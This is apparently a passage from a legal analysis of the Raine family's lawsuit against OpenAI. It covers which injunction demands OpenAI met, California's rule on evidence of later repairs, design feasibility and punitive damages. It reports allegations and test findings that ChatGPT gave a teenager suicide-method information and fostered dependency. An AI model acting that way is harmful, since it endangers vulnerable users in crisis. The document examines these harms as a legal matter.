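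The effect of the Raines' suit is hard to separate from that of the regulators, because the suit helped bring the regulators in. The California and Delaware letter cited deaths that lawsuits and news coverage had made public. Edelson said his team was talking to state attorneys from both parties, Gizmodo reported. The suit therefore probably influenced OpenAI more through publicity and political attention than through the money a jury might award. OpenAI would likely have improved its models without the suit, but it might have taken longer to involve parents.

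### What the Raines asked for and what OpenAI did

In *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025), the family asked for an injunction, a court order that would make OpenAI change ChatGPT. The table compares their eight demands with the measures OpenAI had taken by December 2026.

| Demand | OpenAI's measures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory age verification | Estimates ages; some adults must prove theirs to lift teenage settings | Partly done |
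| Parental consent and controls for all minors | Optional controls; no check that a parent has consented | Partly done |
| Automatic end to chats that discuss methods of self-harm or suicide | Refuses to give methods but continues the chat | Not done |
| Mandatory reports to parents when minors express suicidal thoughts | Alerts to linked parents after human review | Partly done |
| Fixed refusals on methods that users cannot get around | Rules and training against giving methods, with lapses in tests | Partly done |
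| Prominent warnings about psychological dependency | Break reminders, but no announced warning about dependency itself | Not done |
| No marketing to minors without safety disclosures | Publishes parents' guides and some limitations alongside its teen product | Partly done |
| Quarterly audits by an independent monitor | Advisers and outside clinicians, but no monitor with power to audit | Not done |

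OpenAI mostly adopted milder versions of the Raines' demands. It let families choose whether to use measures that the Raines wanted to be mandatory, and it sought advice instead of the supervision they wanted. It also introduced safety routing and an alert system for adults, which the Raines had not requested. It withdrew GPT-4o as well, which was not part of the injunction they sought, though they later criticised OpenAI for leaving the model available.

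Elsewhere in the complaint, the Raines asked OpenAI to delete models and training data built from Adam's conversations and those of other minors without proper safeguards. OpenAI has not announced any such deletion. Retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT did not delete it, and by October 2026 the default setting let OpenAI use linked teenagers' chats to improve its models.

In their amended complaint, the Raines called the changes up to October 2025 "cosmetic" because OpenAI had not restored flat refusals to discuss self-harm. That is too harsh on measures that can alert a parent when a teenager is in crisis. The family also wrongly claimed that the parental controls included no self-harm alerts, which OpenAI had launched three weeks earlier. Their stronger objection was that the protection was optional, since a teenager in crisis may never have linked an account to a parent's.

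They also cited a proposal from a group of clinicians that was less drastic than ending the chat. Whenever a user expressed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT would immediately say that it was not human and could not provide the necessary support, then direct the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. This would address the false sense of companionship, though users could start to ignore a standard message if it appeared dozens of times.

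The partial changes also affect whether a court orders further changes. OpenAI can argue that a judge need not order what the company already does. The Raines can reply that OpenAI could reverse a voluntary change, as it did when it brought GPT-4o back a day after removing it. The argument for an order is strongest on outside audits, because without them the public depends on OpenAI to report whether its safeguards work.

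### When a repair counts as evidence

If a shopkeeper fixes a loose stair after a customer falls, California does not let the customer use the repair to prove carelessness. Section 1151 of the state's Evidence Code makes later precautions "inadmissible to prove negligence or culpable conduct in connection with the event", as quoted in FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code*. The rule exists mainly because people might put off repairs that could be used against them in court. A repair is also weak proof of carelessness, since the shopkeeper may have learned of the loose stair only from the fall.

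The rule is different for strict liability, as the Supreme Court of California held in *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974). The plaintiff was a passenger in a vehicle that fell into a canyon, and he blamed its aluminium gear box. The jury heard that the manufacturer had switched to iron three years after the accident, and awarded him $700,000. The court upheld the award, reasoning that section 1151 covers negligence and culpable conduct, neither of which a strict liability plaintiff has to prove. It also thought a mass producer was unlikely to leave a product unimproved, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of the improvement out of one trial.

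Justice William Clark dissented. He argued that a company may change a product for humane reasons or to cut costs, and that carmakers alter hundreds of details every year without admitting a defect in each. His argument applies well to ChatGPT, which OpenAI updates constantly. Merritt (1975), in *Ault v. International Harvester Co*, also called the decision an assault on the traditional rule.

The Supreme Court of California nevertheless extended *Ault* to warnings in *Schelbauer v. Butler Manufacturing Co.* (1984). An ironworker had slipped on an oily roofing panel and fallen 25 feet. The manufacturer later added a warning to its literature, and the court held that the jury could hear about that warning on the strict liability claim.

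Negligence plaintiffs have much less freedom to use later changes as evidence. In *McIntyre v. Colonies-Pacific, LLC* (2014), robbers had attacked a jeweller in a shopping centre, and the centre's owner then hired a security patrol. The jeweller wanted to use the patrol to prove causation, not carelessness, but the trial judge still excluded it under section 1151, according to the law firm Haight Brown & Bonesteel (2014). A California appeal court upheld the ruling. But plaintiffs can sometimes introduce a repair for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or proving that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it, according to Advocate's *Admitting subsequent repairs into evidence*.

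The Raines sue for both strict liability and negligence. A judge could let the jury consider the parental controls when deciding strict liability but tell it to ignore them when deciding negligence, which jurors may find hard to do. In *Schelbauer*, the jury heard about the new warning and found the manufacturer liable on both grounds. OpenAI could also ask the judge to exclude evidence of a particular change, arguing that the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs the evidence's value.

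The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product therefore also affects the evidence, because without strict liability the Raines would lose their main way to show a jury OpenAI's later changes.

### Was a safer design feasible?

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court held that once a plaintiff shows a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury can consider whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what drawbacks it would have had. OpenAI's later changes to ChatGPT are directly relevant to those questions.

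Parental controls are the Raines' best example of a change OpenAI could have made earlier. OpenAI launched them about a month after the suit, and they are mostly ordinary account settings that did not depend on a new model, so it would struggle to argue that it could not have built them before April 2025. Its better reply is that they might not have saved Adam, because he would have had to accept a link to a parent's account and an alert would have had to arrive in time. The missing alerts in later tests support that reply, but to use them as evidence, OpenAI would have to argue that its own safeguard is unreliable.

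Safety routing is a closer call. OpenAI can point out that GPT-5-thinking, the model it first named for sensitive chats, did not exist when Adam died. But OpenAI was already selling earlier reasoning models to subscribers, and its software could flag messages about self-harm. The Raines can argue that it therefore had the parts of a similar system. OpenAI can reply that it had not yet shown that the older models would handle such chats better.

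GPT-4o's retirement is weaker evidence of a defect, because OpenAI regularly replaces models and the ones that replaced GPT-4o in February 2026 were not available in April 2025. If OpenAI says it retired the model because few people used it, the retirement may not count as a safety measure under section 1151. If OpenAI says it acted for safety, it strengthens its case for excluding evidence of the retirement from the negligence claims, but gives the Raines a statement they can use for strict liability.

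OpenAI can cite users' reactions to these changes as evidence of the original design's benefits. Some users said GPT-4o had helped them through crises, and many complained that routing interrupted harmless conversations. Those complaints are relevant to the drawbacks of a safer design, but they do little to justify giving a teenager information about suicide methods.

### Warnings, knowledge and punishment

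A warning that OpenAI added after Adam's death would not show what it knew before he died. That knowledge matters even under strict liability, according to *Anderson v. Owens Corning*, a 1991 California asbestos case. The Raines therefore need evidence from before his death for their failure-to-warn claim, and section 1151 does not restrict such evidence.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in 2020, policy researcher Gretchen Krueger tested OpenAI's technology with questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She said some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". They also report that in autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their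 difficulties may have led to the heavy use, rather than the reverse, but the finding gave OpenAI a reason to investigate dependency months before Adam died.

To win punitive damages, the Raines have to show malice, oppression or fraud, which can include conscious disregard for safety. The court in *Ault* noted that "culpable conduct" in section 1151 includes reckless misconduct, so the family probably cannot use a later safeguard to prove recklessness. But section 1151 covers only precautions that a company takes, so the Raines may have more success with OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o and keep it on sale, if they can persuade the judge that the company's conduct after Adam's death is evidence of its attitude before it.

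OpenAI can present the changes as evidence that it took the problem seriously and does not need to be punished. It already does so in public. In October 2025, a spokesperson responded to the amended complaint with a statement, published by Fox News, that listed crisis hotlines, rerouting, break reminders and parental controls. If OpenAI makes the same argument at trial, it will have a harder time objecting when the Raines ask why those safeguards came so late.

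### Different dates and different courts

Section 1151 applies only to measures a company takes after the event. Every change in the timeline came after Adam Raine's death, but most came before Mathias Habib's in April 2026. Habib's family can cite those earlier changes to argue that OpenAI knew the danger, and OpenAI can cite them to argue that it had taken reasonable care. Claims over earlier harm continued after OpenAI removed GPT-4o. In *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed four months later, the plaintiff blames the model for Alice Carrier's suicide.

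In federal court, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has barred using later safety measures to prove a product defect, even in strict liability cases, since a 1997 amendment, as *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases* explains. Federal judges can still admit them for other purposes, such as proving that the measures were feasible if the defendant disputes it. Suzanne Adams's estate, which is suing in state court, could therefore use safety routing as evidence that GPT-4o was defective, while Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate, which is suing in federal court, could not.
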